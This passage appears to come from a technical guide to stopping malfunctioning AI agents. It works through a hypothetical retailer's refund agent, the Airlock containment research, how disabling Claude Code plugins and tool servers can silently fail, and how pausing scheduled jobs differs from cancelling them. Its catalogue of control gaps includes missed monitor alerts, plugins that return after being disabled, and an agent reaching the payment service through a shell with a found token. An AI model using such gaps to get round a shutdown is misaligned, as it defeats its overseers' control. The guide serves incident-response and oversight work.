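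| Email script left by a worker that has since restarted | Process list on the second machine | Retailer's administrator | Send 40 emails |
| Nightly job | Scheduler | Retailer's administrator | Issue 600 refunds from 02:00 |
| Cron entry that a worker created | Cron table on the third machine | Retailer's administrator | Start the retries at 02:00 |
| Five failed refunds awaiting a retry | File on the third machine | Retailer's administrator | Become 5 refunds |
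| Webhook for returned parcels | Warehouse system's settings | Warehouse's IT team | Start a run for each parcel scanned after 06:00 |
| Three shipping messages | Warehouse's message queue | Warehouse's IT team | Send 3 coats |
| Three coats set aside | Stock system | Warehouse manager | Supply the coats for those messages |
| Access tokens, including copies | Payment service's security page | Payment account's administrator | Give up to 60 minutes' access each |
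| Two refunds already accepted | Payment service's records | Payment service, if anyone | Reach 2 customers |

Suppose the administrator disables the payments plugin in the data centre and pauses the nightly job, as in the earlier example. The cloud worker could still issue up to 120 refunds over the next hour, and its helper could issue 30. The cron entry runs a script that contacts the payment service directly with a saved token, so disabling the plugin doesn't prevent its 5 retries. Including the 2 refunds already accepted, up to 157 could still go out, along with 3 coats and 40 emails.

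The administrator may not be able to check every row in time. If the hosting firm's session page won't load, the entry for the cloud worker should read "unknown", and the retailer should treat the worker as active. Zhu and Wang's protocol for certifying a stop likewise never counts missing evidence as success. The administrator may only be able to write down the order numbers and times of the two accepted refunds, so that the finance team can recognise the payments when they appear.

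## Choosing how much to stop

Every item in the retailer's inventory could still act at 01:50, but the administrator may not want to stop them all. If the agent has overpaid one customer, shutting everything down also delays refunds that other customers are waiting for. If the cause is a price list that all four workers have read, stopping one worker leaves the other three issuing wrong refunds. The administrator often has to choose how much to stop before anyone knows the cause.

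### From one tool to everything

Suppose the payments plugin contains one tool for issuing refunds and another for looking up past payments, and the wholesale department runs its own agents. The retailer can then choose from five levels.

| What to stop | What it protects | Healthy work it ends | Evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool (refunds) | Money that leaves through that tool | Correct refunds | All the bad effects come from this tool, and no other tool can produce them |
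| One plugin (payments) | Everything the plugin can reach, including payment records | Correct refunds and payment lookups | The plugin or its connection looks faulty, or nobody can tell which of its tools is |
| One agent (one worker) | Everything that worker can change | A quarter of the refunds, and that worker's replies | The fault is in this worker, and no other agent has used its output |
| A group (all four workers) | Everything the refund agent can change | All automated refunds and replies | The workers share the cause, such as a price list |
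| Everything | Every system that any of the retailer's agents can change | The wholesale agents' work too | The cause is unknown, and the harm is serious and may be spreading |

Products differ in how much their switches can stop. *Kill Switches*, from the manual for MCP Ambassador, a product that manages tool servers, describes one switch for a single tool and another for a whole server. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a switch that can stop anything from a single request or conversation to a customer's entire account. MintMCP documents a broad switch that cuts off human users as well as agents. It leaves the administrators' screens and the logs working so that someone can investigate and later turn the service back on.

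Three overpaid refunds from one worker could justify almost any of these levels, depending on the cause. If a customer typed misleading text into one conversation, pausing that conversation may be enough. If the worker is running an outdated copy of the refund tool, the administrator can stop that worker. But if the worker read a wrong price list, the administrator has to stop every worker that read the same list.

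A lack of alerts from the other workers is weak evidence that they are healthy. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only 8 attacks every time.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) suggests asking where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive way to halt it is, who controls that mechanism, and how to verify the result. At 02:00, the choice may depend on who can be reached. If nobody who controls the least disruptive mechanism is available, the administrator needs a broader stop that someone available can carry out.

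### Who may give the order

A narrow stop does little damage if it is a mistake, so an operator can let many people order one. In a guide on the website of ServiceNow, a platform for business workflows, ordinary staff can cancel one agent's workflow, but only an administrator can end the underlying job on the platform. The retailer could similarly let any customer-service employee pause the refund tool and let the manager on duty stop all four workers.

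The person who orders a broad stop also needs the authority to overrule whoever runs the agent. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires that risk and compliance staff at trading firms have enough authority to challenge the staff responsible for an algorithm when it disrupts the market. Outside suppliers shouldn't be able to veto a stop. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not binding, advises trading firms to write contracts that let them suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent. The retailer should check that its contract with the cloud hosting firm gives it the same right.

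Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at an alert and advised against stopping. According to Axios, the company's responders must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The refund agent could issue 240 refunds in that time, so the retailer would do better to pause it first and investigate afterwards.

Governments may also begin to order stops. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes a US bill, introduced in July 2026, that would force developers to slow, suspend or shut down AI systems that risk catastrophic damage. Feldgoise and colleagues note that some proposals would let officials order the shutdown themselves. Such an order would target the developer, but the retailer could lose its model as a result.

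### Stopping widely first and releasing work later

In August 2025, Salesforce, whose software stores companies' customer records, had to choose how much to stop during a data theft. Hackers had stolen access tokens from Drift, a chat application made by Salesloft, and used them to copy Salesforce customers' data. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Salesforce and Salesloft began with a fairly narrow step, revoking Drift's tokens on 20 August.

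On 28 August, Google's security researchers updated their report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), to warn that the theft also affected Drift's connections to other services. According to Martin's *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks*, Salesforce disabled its connection to Drift that day and, within hours, its connections to every Salesloft product. It later restored all of them except Drift.

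The broad stop interrupted legitimate work. Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) directed customers to import their records by hand from spreadsheet files. Stopping Drift alone might have been enough, but Salesforce had just learned that the first estimate of the damage was too small. Disconnecting an uncompromised product could be reversed later, unlike the theft of records.

The same reasoning applies to the refund agent. Stopping all four workers for ten minutes delays about 80 refunds, which can go out afterwards. If the administrator stops only one worker and the other three have also read the wrong price list, about 60 wrong refunds go out in those ten minutes, and the retailer may never recover the money. A broad stop is harder to justify when delay does harm. For example, stopping a bank's agent that blocks stolen cards lets thieves keep spending.

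Stopping widely first also works better when the stop is easy to undo. MuleSoft, describing its own product, promises that one "Restore" command returns an agent to its exact state before the stop, so that a false alarm wastes only seconds. But the restored agent would still have the wrong price list in its memory. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced guidance from security agencies in five countries. In the passage that TinyFish quotes, the agencies also advise putting resilience, reversibility and the containment of risk ahead of efficiency.

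### How Airlock finds a smaller stop

To release healthy work, the administrator needs to know which agents the fault has reached. Airlock, a system Zhan and colleagues presented in November 2026, records this while the agents run. A supervising program on each machine handles every message, file and command an agent sends or receives, and logs which agent read what. The agents never hold the passwords for the devices they control, so even a command to a lamp has to go through the supervising program.

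When an alert identifies a faulty output, a central controller traces it forward through the logs. The controller marks every run that read the output, then everything those runs produced, then every run that read those products. It doesn't mark an agent that read another agent's work before that other agent received the bad data.

Airlock's default response, full quarantine, pauses every marked run, blocks its outgoing actions, and holds the files and commands it has already produced. The other response, the optimised cut, tries to block less:

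1. The controller blocks the routes from the marked runs to the effects that the operator wants to protect. If one of those effects is about to happen, it adds a wider temporary hold.
2. It waits until every machine involved has confirmed its blocks and the controller has read that machine's log up to the confirmation. An entry that arrives late could reveal another agent that read the bad data.
3. Once no route to a protected effect remains open, the controller looks for the cheapest set of blocks that keeps all the routes closed, and lifts the other temporary holds. If a confirmation is missing, it lifts nothing.

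The controller weighs each block by an estimate of the healthy work it would end. By default, it allows 50 milliseconds for planning and 400 for the order to reach a machine, so it relies on a block only if the effect it would prevent is more than 450 milliseconds away. For example, it would rely on blocking a lamp command due in two seconds, but not one due in 0.3 seconds.

### What survived in the smart home

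The smart-home test involved three agents: the planner that supplied the faulty schedule, the assistant that controlled the lamp, and an automation agent that controlled two other devices without reading the schedule. The late alert came 15 seconds into the assistant's service. In other runs, an early alert came before the assistant had read the schedule. The table gives averages over five runs, with the early alert's figure first.

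| Control | Wrong lamp commands | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 / 13 | 45 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 0 / 13 | 0 / 33 | 45 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 / 0 | 45 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Full quarantine | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
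| Optimised cut | 0 / 0 | 35.6 / 32.6 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |

Blocking the schedule was the best choice when the alert came early, but it was useless when the alert came late because the assistant already had the faulty entry in its memory. Blocking all devices protected the lamp, but it also stopped the automation agent, which had done nothing wrong, and the assistant kept giving wrong answers.

Under the late alert, full quarantine did exactly as well as stopping the team. The optimised cut also protected the lamp, but it let through nearly all the wrong answers because the researchers had set it to protect devices, not replies. No control produced a correct answer after the late alert, since none could remove the bad entry from the assistant's memory. Under the early alert, the average of 9 correct answers comes entirely from one of the five runs, in which Airlock blocked the schedule in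 time and all 45 answers were correct.

The optimised cut therefore depends on what the operator counts as harm. In a simulation of the early alert, when wrong replies had no value, the cut blocked the schedule in all 120 runs and every answer was correct. When wrong replies counted as useful work, the cut let through 13,556 of them. The retailer would have to make the same decision about a worker that can no longer pay refunds but still promises customers the wrong amounts.

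### Results with language models and larger workflows

In a second experiment, language models prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar, switching real lamps and posting announcements. The 161 runs used models including GPT 6.1 sol, Gemini 4 and Opus 5.5. When the researchers corrupted a booking, the model that read it accepted it every time. In 20 runs without containment, Gemma 4 and the cloud models caused 75 wrong effects after the alert. With either form of Airlock, none of the models caused any.

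The optimised cut saved useful work when the fault began with the main planner. Full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered, while the cut let the assistant answer five correctly. Only one question concerned the corrupted room, so most of the assistant's information was still right.

Zhan and colleagues used scripted programs instead of language models in the seven benchmark workflows. Each workflow had seven agents, and in some workflows bad data crossed from one team to another. The table covers 54 runs with faults. "Work kept" is the median share of threatened healthy work that finished without anyone having to redo it.

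| Control | Runs with no wrong effect after the alert | Work kept |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty source | 3 of 54 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 of 54 | 99% |
| Block all protected effects | 54 of 54 | 65% |
| Stop everything downstream | 54 of 54 | 38% |
| Full quarantine | 54 of 54 | 83% |
| Optimised cut | 54 of 54 | 100% |

Stopping the team had worked in the smart home, but it failed in most of these runs because agents on other teams had already read the bad output. A simpler version of Airlock, which held the affected files and effects without pausing any agents, also prevented every wrong effect and kept 94% of the work. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing which agents read what, and less from the mathematics of the cut.

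The cut's advantage over full quarantine was also too small to distinguish from chance in matched runs of these workflows. The advantage became clear when faulty agents kept starting new tasks and taking extra actions. In ten such pairs of runs, the cut kept all the threatened healthy work, while quarantine kept 54%.

### What Airlock depends on

Airlock can block only what passes through its supervising programs. In the meeting rooms, the researchers checked all 1,870 lamp changes against Airlock's records and found that none had bypassed it. The retailer's cron entry would bypass it because the entry contacts the payment service directly. The design also assumes that agents may malfunction but won't try to evade the controls.

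In the main comparisons, the researchers told Airlock where the fault had begun. In a separate test of 36 runs, they told it only about a symptom further down the chain. Airlock started from that symptom, and 9 runs had wrong effects after the alert. All 9 were in the workflow where the fault was in the original plan, which other branches had also used. A retailer that traces forward from one wrong refund could miss the other workers that read the same price list.

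Running more agents caused a more serious problem. When the researchers ran 63 agents, the controller could not read the logs fast enough and fell behind, at times by a minute or more. Only 1 of 22 runs stayed free of wrong effects after the alert. The controller never declared the fault contained and released nothing early, so it didn't mislead the operator, but it couldn't block effects that it detected too late. The researchers give the prototype's limit as roughly ten agents on three machines.

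The logs can also make the fault look larger than it is, because they record what an agent read but not whether it affected the agent's work. In a trial with three coding agents, Airlock marked 11 of 22 entries on a shared board as affected, but agents had written outdated text only three times.

### Are kill switches too blunt?

*Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026) rejects the kill switch in favour of containment. Smith is right that broad stops can sacrifice healthy work. When Zhan and colleagues used A2A's own controls to cancel every agent, they prevented all wrong effects in 42 runs but preserved none of the healthy work that was at risk. TechTarget advises against a global stop for a minor fault, such as unplanned spending, and suggests slowing the agent down or isolating the failing part instead.

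But the broad stops in these tests contained the incidents, and the narrow ones often failed. Cancelling only the faulty agent prevented further wrong effects in 12 of the same 42 runs. A broad stop can also fail if it misses a worker, but it doesn't require the operator to know which agents read the bad output.

Many operators cannot find that out. None of the seven agent frameworks and protocols that Zhan and colleagues reviewed has a control that finds the agents downstream of a faulty output. Some operators may not know which agents they have. McEachran quotes the US congressman Josh Gottheimer as saying that agents were loose in networks where "nobody can see them". Gottheimer was arguing for a bill, but his claim is consistent with the gaps in monitoring that the AI Agent Index found.

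Even a product built for selective stops has to be set up in advance. MuleSoft advertises that quarantining an agent blocks it at every model proxy, the gateway through which an agent reaches its model. But according to its setup instructions, administrators have to install the policy on each proxy where they may want to contain an agent, and enter the same identity rule that the detection system uses. An administrator who skips a proxy may not find out until an incident.

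Keeping these records needn't slow the work much. Handovers between agents took longer under Airlock than under A2A, but whole workflows finished within 8.5% of A2A's time. The retailer could start with a log of which worker read which version of the price list. Until it has that log, it should stop all four workers whenever it suspects a pricing fault, then release each one after checking what it has read.

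## Disabling a plugin or tool

Suppose the retailer wants to stop refunds but keep the four workers answering customers. Disabling the payments plugin may not be enough, because "disabled" can mean any of five changes, some of which let refunds continue.

### Five meanings of "disabled"

| What changes | What stops at once | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The harness hides the tool from the model | The tool no longer appears in the model's list | Calls in progress, and new calls that the model writes from memory |
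| The harness refuses calls to the tool | New calls through that harness | Calls in progress, and calls through any other program |
| The harness unloads the plugin's code | New calls into that code, if the unloading succeeds | Anything the code started that is still running |
| Somebody ends the tool server's process | Work inside that process | Programs the server started, and requests already with the payment service |
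| The outside service refuses the agent's access | New requests that use that access, from any program | Refunds already accepted, and requests that use different access |

Hiding is the weakest of the five. In Claude Code, a user can hide a skill, a set of written instructions that the model loads for a particular job. According to Anthropic's *settings reference*, one value of the setting removes the skill from the model's view, but a person can still start it by typing its name. Similarly, if a harness only hides a refund tool, the model may still request a refund from memory, and the harness may carry it out.

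If the harness refuses a tool call, the call doesn't run, whatever the model writes. In one version of its desktop app, Anthropic lets administrators mark each tool on a managed tool server as "allow", "ask" or "blocked". With a control like this, the retailer could block refunds and keep payment lookups, but the cron entry's retries would bypass the block.

Every refund has to pass through the payment service, so the service can stop those retries too, but only if it also rejects the token saved in the cron script.

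### Refuse first, unload last

The administrator should first block new refund calls, then deal with the calls in progress, and only then unload the plugin. Blocking new calls first keeps the list of calls in progress from growing while the administrator checks it.

Unloading too early can also lose the result of a call in progress. A tool server that sent a refund request at 01:49:58 may still be waiting for the payment service's answer at 01:50:00. If the administrator ends the server then, the customer may still get the money, but the worker will record a failed call. A later retry could then refund the same customer twice.

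The plugin may also contain a safeguard. Claude Code plugins can include hooks, small programs that run at set moments and can block a tool call. If the payments plugin has a hook that blocks unusually large refunds, disabling the plugin removes the hook along with the refund tool. A worker that can reach the payment service another way would then have fewer limits.

In Claude Code, a refusal may also take effect sooner than disabling a plugin does. Documentation that Anthropic published in June 2026 lists permission rules among the settings that a running session picks up without a restart. Anthropic's *discover plugins* explains that Claude Code normally disables a plugin when the user closes the plugin panel, but leaves the change pending if it would invalidate the prompt cache. This cache saves the model from reprocessing the start of a conversation, which includes the list of tools.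 Claude Code shows a warning, and the user has to force a reload to apply the change. If the administrator missed that warning on all three local workers for ten minutes, the workers could issue 60 more refunds.

If the plugin's own code is dangerous, for instance because an attacker has altered it, the administrator should instead end its tool server immediately, then use the payment service's list to work out which refunds went through.

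### Why code is hard to unload

When a program loads a plugin, it copies the plugin's code into memory, and other parts of the program start to depend on that code. A thread, a sequence of instructions that runs alongside the rest of the program, may be partway through running the plugin's code. Another part of the program may hold a callback, a function the plugin registered to run later. An open connection may deliver its next message to the plugin. Deleting the plugin's files changes none of this, because the program is using the copy in memory.

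Developers write many agents in Python, which has no general command for unloading a module (a file of code). A programmer can delete the module from Python's list of loaded modules, but the code stays in memory as long as anything still refers to it, and Python loads a second copy the next time the program imports the module. Reloading has a similar limitation, because objects created from the old code keep using it. If the retailer lowered a module's refund limit to zero and reloaded the module, a refund object created before the change could still apply the old limit.

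Java can unload a plugin's code only when nothing in use refers to its class loader, the object that brought the code into the running program. One thread left running can therefore keep the whole plugin in memory. Since version 20, Java has also had no way to force a thread to stop, because a forced stop could leave shared data half-changed, so the plugin's own code has to end its threads when it receives a request to stop.

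OSGi is a system for adding and removing parts of a running Java program. Even after an administrator uninstalls a part, the code it shared stays available to the parts that were using it until somebody refreshes them or restarts the system.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is stricter and normally refuses to remove a module, such as a device driver, that is in use. It keeps a count of each module's users. To remove a module with no users, the kernel blocks new ones, runs the module's cleanup code and then frees its memory, which is much the same order as recommended here. The cleanup code has to cancel every timer the module set. If it misses one, the kernel may later try to run code that no longer exists and crash the machine. Some kernels let an administrator force a removal, which carries the same risk.

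With agent plugins too, the code in memory can differ from the files on disk. Anthropic notes that when Claude Code updates a plugin automatically, the running session keeps the version it has already loaded. If the supplier of the payments plugin published a corrected version at 01:45, every machine could have the new files by 01:50 while the workers were still running the faulty code. The background monitors described earlier are another example of this mismatch.

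Ending the whole process is more reliable than unloading part of it, because the operating system stops the process's threads, closes its connections and frees its memory whether or not the plugin shuts down properly. For the retailer, this would also interrupt any complaint the worker was handling.

### Tool servers that outlive their plugin

Running a tool in a separate server should avoid the unloading problem, because the administrator can stop the server without stopping the harness. But users of several products have found tool servers still running after the harness should have stopped them.

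In *MCP server process is not terminated*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that a server's process kept running after they switched the server off in the settings. The reply called this a bug and suggested ending the process by hand. Restarting didn't help another user, Aniket_B, who counted orphans, which are processes that keep running after the program that started them has stopped. *MCP Process Leak / Orphaned Children on Restart* lists 7 orphans after the first restart and 42 after the fifth, in addition to the 7 servers Cursor was using.

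*The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) relays a report from a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who had set up five tool servers. The user found 1,537 orphaned processes of a type that many tool servers run on, along with 1,319 leftover Codex processes. Together they used about 37 gigabytes of memory.

A server can be labeled "stopped" while its process is still running. In *Fix MCP server processes leaking as zombies (#54793)*, Feldman traced one such leak in the code editor Zed. Zed's stop routine ended only servers marked as running. If a server was still marked as starting, Zed changed the label to "stopped" without ending the process. Feldman changed the routine to send the stop regardless of the label.

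Most of these users complained about memory use, and none reported an orphan that kept causing effects. An orphan usually gets no new calls, because the harness has closed the channel that carried them. But it may finish a call it already accepted, run its own timers, or hold an access token in memory. A leftover payments server is probably idle, but the administrator can't tell that from the process list.

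According to the reply in *MCP server process leak*, some developers write their servers to watch the input channel and exit when it closes. This is a form of cooperative cancellation, since it works only if the server's code contains the check. The retailer should test its payments server by closing the harness and checking whether the server's process exits.

*Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) defines an addition to MCP that can make another company's tool server even harder to stop. The extension lets the server answer a call with a task identifier and finish the work later. The server controls when this happens, and it must store the task durably before it replies. The harness should save the identifier so it can resume checking on the task after a crash.

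If the payments server accepted a batch of 30 refunds as one task, disabling the plugin would not end the task, but it would remove the connection the harness needs to check on it or ask the server to cancel it. The administrator should copy the identifiers of unfinished tasks before disabling the plugin.

### How a disabled plugin comes back

Another settings file can turn a disabled plugin back on. Claude Code reads user, project and organisation settings, among others. If an employee turns off the payments plugin in their personal settings but the project's shared settings turn it on, the project's settings take precedence. The employee can override them on one machine with a local settings file. An administrator can override all of these through managed settings, which the organisation deploys.

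Synchronisation can also bring a plugin back. When a user is signed in, Claude Code on their own machine downloads the plugins enabled for their online account, as a cloud session does. Each synced copy has a separate name ending in "@synced", so it stays on when the user turns off the copy from a marketplace (a catalogue of plugins). An organisation can also mark a plugin as required, which prevents its members from turning it off.

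A plugin managed through the online console can remain available after the organisation tries to disable it. According to Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization*, a group's setting replaces the organisation-wide setting, and someone in several groups gets the most permissive one. If the retailer makes the payments plugin unavailable to everyone, but the customer-service group still has it installed by default, customer service keeps it. A failed synchronisation also leaves members with the last version they received. If the retailer deletes the plugin from its repository but a later step fails, the plugin could remain on every machine.

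According to Anthropic's documentation, if no setting turns a plugin off, it starts enabled when another enabled plugin depends on it, even if its author set it to start off. Explicitly turning a plugin off is therefore safer than leaving it out of the settings. Claude Code also will not disable a plugin that another enabled plugin needs, and instead prints a command that disables both. A script that ignores this message could report success while the plugin is still on.

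Another copy of the plugin may be elsewhere on the machine. A plugin developer can start Claude Code with an option that loads a plugin from a folder for one session. Claude Code identifies a plugin by both its name and its marketplace, so the same payments plugin from two marketplaces counts as two plugins. In a bug report, MadAppGang described projects that loaded version 2.0.0 of a plugin from another project's stored files, even though some of them had version 4.0.2 installed. An administrator who replaced the faulty version in one project might not have changed which version the others were running.

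A plugin can come back even after someone removes it completely, if something reinstalls it. For example, a setup script that installs the company's standard plugins every morning will restore the payments plugin unless somebody edits the script. A Cursor user reportedly removed a plugin's marketplace and deleted the stored files, but both came back after a restart.

### Rules for installing and rules for running

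An administrator in a hurry may block the marketplace that supplied the plugin, which doesn't necessarily affect copies already on the machines. Claude Code has separate settings for these two jobs:

| Claude Code setting | New installations | Plugins already installed |
|---|---|---|
| `strictKnownMarketplaces` | Allows only the listed marketplaces | No general check when they load |
| `blockedMarketplaces` | Refuses the listed marketplaces | No general check when they load |
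| `enabledPlugins`, with the plugin set to `false` | Refuses that plugin, if set in managed settings | Turns that plugin off |
| `disableCommandPluginSources` | Refuses plugins that install by running a command | Stops loading plugins of that kind |
| `syncClaudeAiPlugins`, set to `false` | Stops downloads from the online account | Stops loading the synced plugins |

Anthropic says Claude Code checks the two marketplace settings when someone adds a marketplace and before a plugin is installed, refreshed or updated. Anthropic doesn't list a check when plugins load, except that plugins users keep in a skills folder stop loading under any allowlist that doesn't include that folder. The retailer's payments plugin, installed from a marketplace months ago, would presumably keep working. Blocking its marketplace could make things worse, because the block would also stop the update that repairs the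 plugin.

Anthropic's other apps make fewer checks. Its online service applies the two lists when someone adds a marketplace from a code repository, but Anthropic warns that existing marketplaces stay until someone removes them. The service also doesn't check plugin files that users upload.

GitHub (2026) introduced a setting with the same name, `strictKnownMarketplaces`, for its Copilot coding assistant, and it too limits where users can install plugins from. GitHub's *About enterprise-managed plugin standards* describes a separate part of the policy file that administrators use to block a particular plugin.

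A typing mistake can cancel a block. Claude Code has another setting, `deniedMcpServers`, that blocks tool servers by name. In August 2026, Anthropic documented that Claude Code drops this list with a warning if the whole value is invalid, because it would otherwise have to block servers that nobody had named. If the list of allowed servers is invalid, Claude Code blocks all servers. The administrator can run `claude doctor` to see which entries Claude Code has dropped.

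### Other routes to the same service

A worker whose payments plugin is disabled still has instructions to settle complaints, and it may be able to reach the payment service with another tool. The most general such tool is a shell, which runs any command the model writes. If the worker can find a valid token, it could use the shell to send the same refund request.

Blocking a single command is weak protection. An example in Anthropic's settings documentation denies `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, but a model can send the same request with a few lines of Python. Blocking the destination is better. Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment, where the `sandbox.network.deniedDomains` setting blocks chosen web addresses for every command, even if another rule allows them.

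This setting applies only to commands in the sandbox, so a tool server running outside the sandbox could still reach the payment service. If the company has set up its own proxy (a program that relays web traffic) for the sandbox, that proxy does the filtering instead and needs the same block. Anthropic also notes that managed settings apply only to Claude Code, so they don't affect a developer who uses a different tool.

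The sandbox can also hide saved passwords and tokens from commands, but only the ones that the operator lists. If the retailer lists the payments plugin's token but forgets the copy in the cron script, a worker that opens the script can still read the token. The retailer should also tell the workers that refunds are suspended and what to say to customers. This gives a cooperative model less reason to look for another route, although it isn't a control.

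### What removal leaves behind

Uninstalling a plugin may leave its credentials and data in place. Atlan, a data-management company, documents this for its Claude Code plugin, which records coding sessions, including by default the user's prompts and the data sent to tools. Removing the plugin stops future events from reaching it but does not delete the login credentials, the installed versions of the recording program, its local journal, the records in its outbox or the history of past sessions. A user or administrator has to purge these separately.

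An outbox normally holds records that a program hasn't sent yet. Atlan doesn't say whether anything could still send them after the removal, so an administrator who needs to be sure can check the company's network traffic or ask Atlan.

By contrast, Claude Code's default is to delete the folder it provides for a plugin's own data when the user uninstalls the plugin from the last place where it is installed. This could erase the payments plugin's record of which refunds it had sent, so the retailer should copy the folder first or use the option that keeps it. The administrator should urgently revoke the leftover credentials at the service that issued them, but can leave the journal until the investigation is over.

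### Disabling the payments plugin

If the retailer's workers ran on Claude Code, the administrator could disable the plugin on the three data-centre machines in this order. The administrator would also need to make the same changes for the cloud worker, through its own settings.

1. **Refuse.** At 01:50, add a rule that denies the refund tool but not the lookup tool, and confirm that the next refund request ends in a refusal. If the payment service can refuse new refunds while still answering lookups, turn that on too.
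2. **Settle.** Use the lookup tool to find out what happened to each refund that a worker requested shortly before 01:50. Copy the identifiers of any unfinished tasks.
3. **Unload.** Copy the plugin's data, set the plugin to `false` under its full name in managed settings, and reload each session, forcing the reload if Claude Code leaves the change pending.
4. **End leftovers.** Look for the payments server in each machine's process list and end it, along with any programs it started.
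5. **Close the ways back.** Turn off the synced copy, remove the plugin from setup scripts, and block the payment service's address for shell commands.

Each step can fail without an error message, but most failures leave a sign that the administrator can look for:

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The harness has only hidden the tool | A refund call succeeds after 01:50, although the tool is missing from the model's list |
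| Claude Code has dropped a mistyped rule | `claude doctor` lists the entry, and refund calls keep succeeding |
| The change is still pending | The settings file shows the plugin as off, but the session still offers its tools |
| Old code is still in memory | The worker applies the old refund limit after an update |
| The tool server is still running | The payments server is in the process list with no harness attached to it |
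| The plugin has come back | The refund tool reappears after a restart, perhaps with "synced" as its source |
| The agent is using another route | The payment service lists a refund that matches no call to the refund tool |

To find the last of these, the administrator has to compare the payment service's list with the workers' logs. The cron entry's retries, for instance, would appear only on the payment service's list.

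## Pausing scheduled tasks

Disabling the payments plugin doesn't stop the retailer's nightly job from starting at 02:00, so the administrator has to pause the schedule separately. Suppose the alarm comes late, and the administrator opens the schedule page at 02:10 with the plugin still enabled. By then the job has issued 80 refunds, at 8 a minute. If pausing the schedule doesn't stop the current run, the other 520 will go out too, the last at about 03:15.

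### Pause, empty, cancel or delete

An administrator can pause or delete a schedule, empty its queue, or cancel its current run. Only cancelling is meant to end a run already in progress, such as one that is issuing refunds.

| Action at 02:10 | What it changes | What can still go out |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the schedule | No new run starts at the set time | 520 refunds tonight, plus those of any run already waiting |
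| Empty the queue | Runs waiting to start disappear | 520 tonight, and 600 from 02:00 tomorrow |
| Cancel the current run | Tonight's run ends, if the cancellation works | 600 from 02:00 tomorrow, plus those of any run already waiting |
| Delete the schedule | The stored rule disappears | 520 tonight, if the product lets the run finish |

Runs can queue when one comes due while an earlier one is still working. Temporal's *Schedule*, part of the manual for a system that runs long, multi-step programs, lists six ways to handle this. By default, Temporal skips the new run. The BufferOne setting instead holds one run and starts it as soon as the current one ends. With that setting, if an employee had also started the refund job by hand at 02:05, cancelling the first run at 02:10 could start the second, which would have its own 600 refunds to issue.

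The administrator should therefore pause the schedule, clear any waiting runs, cancel the current run, and check that no other run has taken its place. Cancelling can be slow if the run has to handle the request itself. Temporal also offers termination, which ends a run without waiting for it to respond.

Cancelling the run without pausing the schedule leaves the next night's job in place, even if the schedule has an automatic pause. Temporal can pause a schedule after a run fails or times out, but not after somebody cancels or terminates one. If an administrator relied on that safeguard, another 600 refunds would go out the next night.

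Deleting a schedule can make its current run harder to find. In Temporal, deleting a schedule does not stop its runs, so the administrator has to end them separately. Each run includes the schedule's identifier, which the administrator should copy before deleting the schedule. Pausing is usually the better first step because it also keeps the settings for the investigation.

### How six products handle a pause

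General-purpose schedulers document pausing in more detail than AI products do. The table draws on Kubernetes' *CronJob* and Apache Airflow's *Dag Runs*. Airflow is an open-source scheduler that many companies use for data processing. The table also includes Anthropic's cloud tasks for Claude, ChatGPT's scheduled tasks (OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*), and schedules in Gemini Spark, Google's agent for ongoing personal tasks (Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*).

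| Product | New scheduled starts | Running and queued work | Missed starts on resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | Stop | Jobs that have started continue | One job starts at once, unless a deadline prevents it |
| Airflow | Stop | Running tasks finish | By default, one run for the latest period; with catch-up on, every missed run |
| Temporal | Stop | Runs that have started continue | No replay unless somebody requests one |
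| Claude cloud tasks | Stop | Not stated | Not stated |
| ChatGPT | Stop | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini Spark | Stop | Not stated for a pause | Not stated |

Google describes one similar case, in which a customer's subscription ends and Gemini Spark's schedules pause but tasks in progress finish. In *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, Google warns that users may not be able to stop an unintended scheduled action that runs while they are offline. Although this warning covers a different Google feature, it is a good reason not to assume that a pause ends work already under way. Mistral AI's *Schedule tasks* defines a pause only as stopping future runs without losing the schedule.

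In Airflow, whether pausing stops a job already under way may depend on how the retailer divided it into tasks. Astronomer's *pause_dag*, from a company that sells Airflow services, states that tasks already running will complete. neochaotic's *Concepts & glossary*, from an independent project, says that "pause is not a kill switch", so whole runs continue.

If the nightly job is one long task, all 520 remaining refunds go out under either description of pausing. If it runs as 12 consecutive batches of 50, the second batch is running at 02:10 and has 20 refunds left. Astronomer's description covers those 20 but not the ten later batches, which contain 500 refunds. The retailer could find out what happens to later batches by pausing a harmless job with several steps.

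An Airflow operator can stop a running task by marking it as failed. The task may still run again later, because a colleague who sees the failure may clear it, which makes Airflow rerun the task. The administrator should leave a note on the incident before anyone clears the task.

Status labels can also make a completed run look unfinished. In Claude's cloud tasks, a run's label changes from success to "Cancelled" if somebody later archives its session, so a run that issued all 600 refunds could appear as cancelled the next morning. Anthropic explains that these labels describe how the session ended, not whether Claude completed the work.

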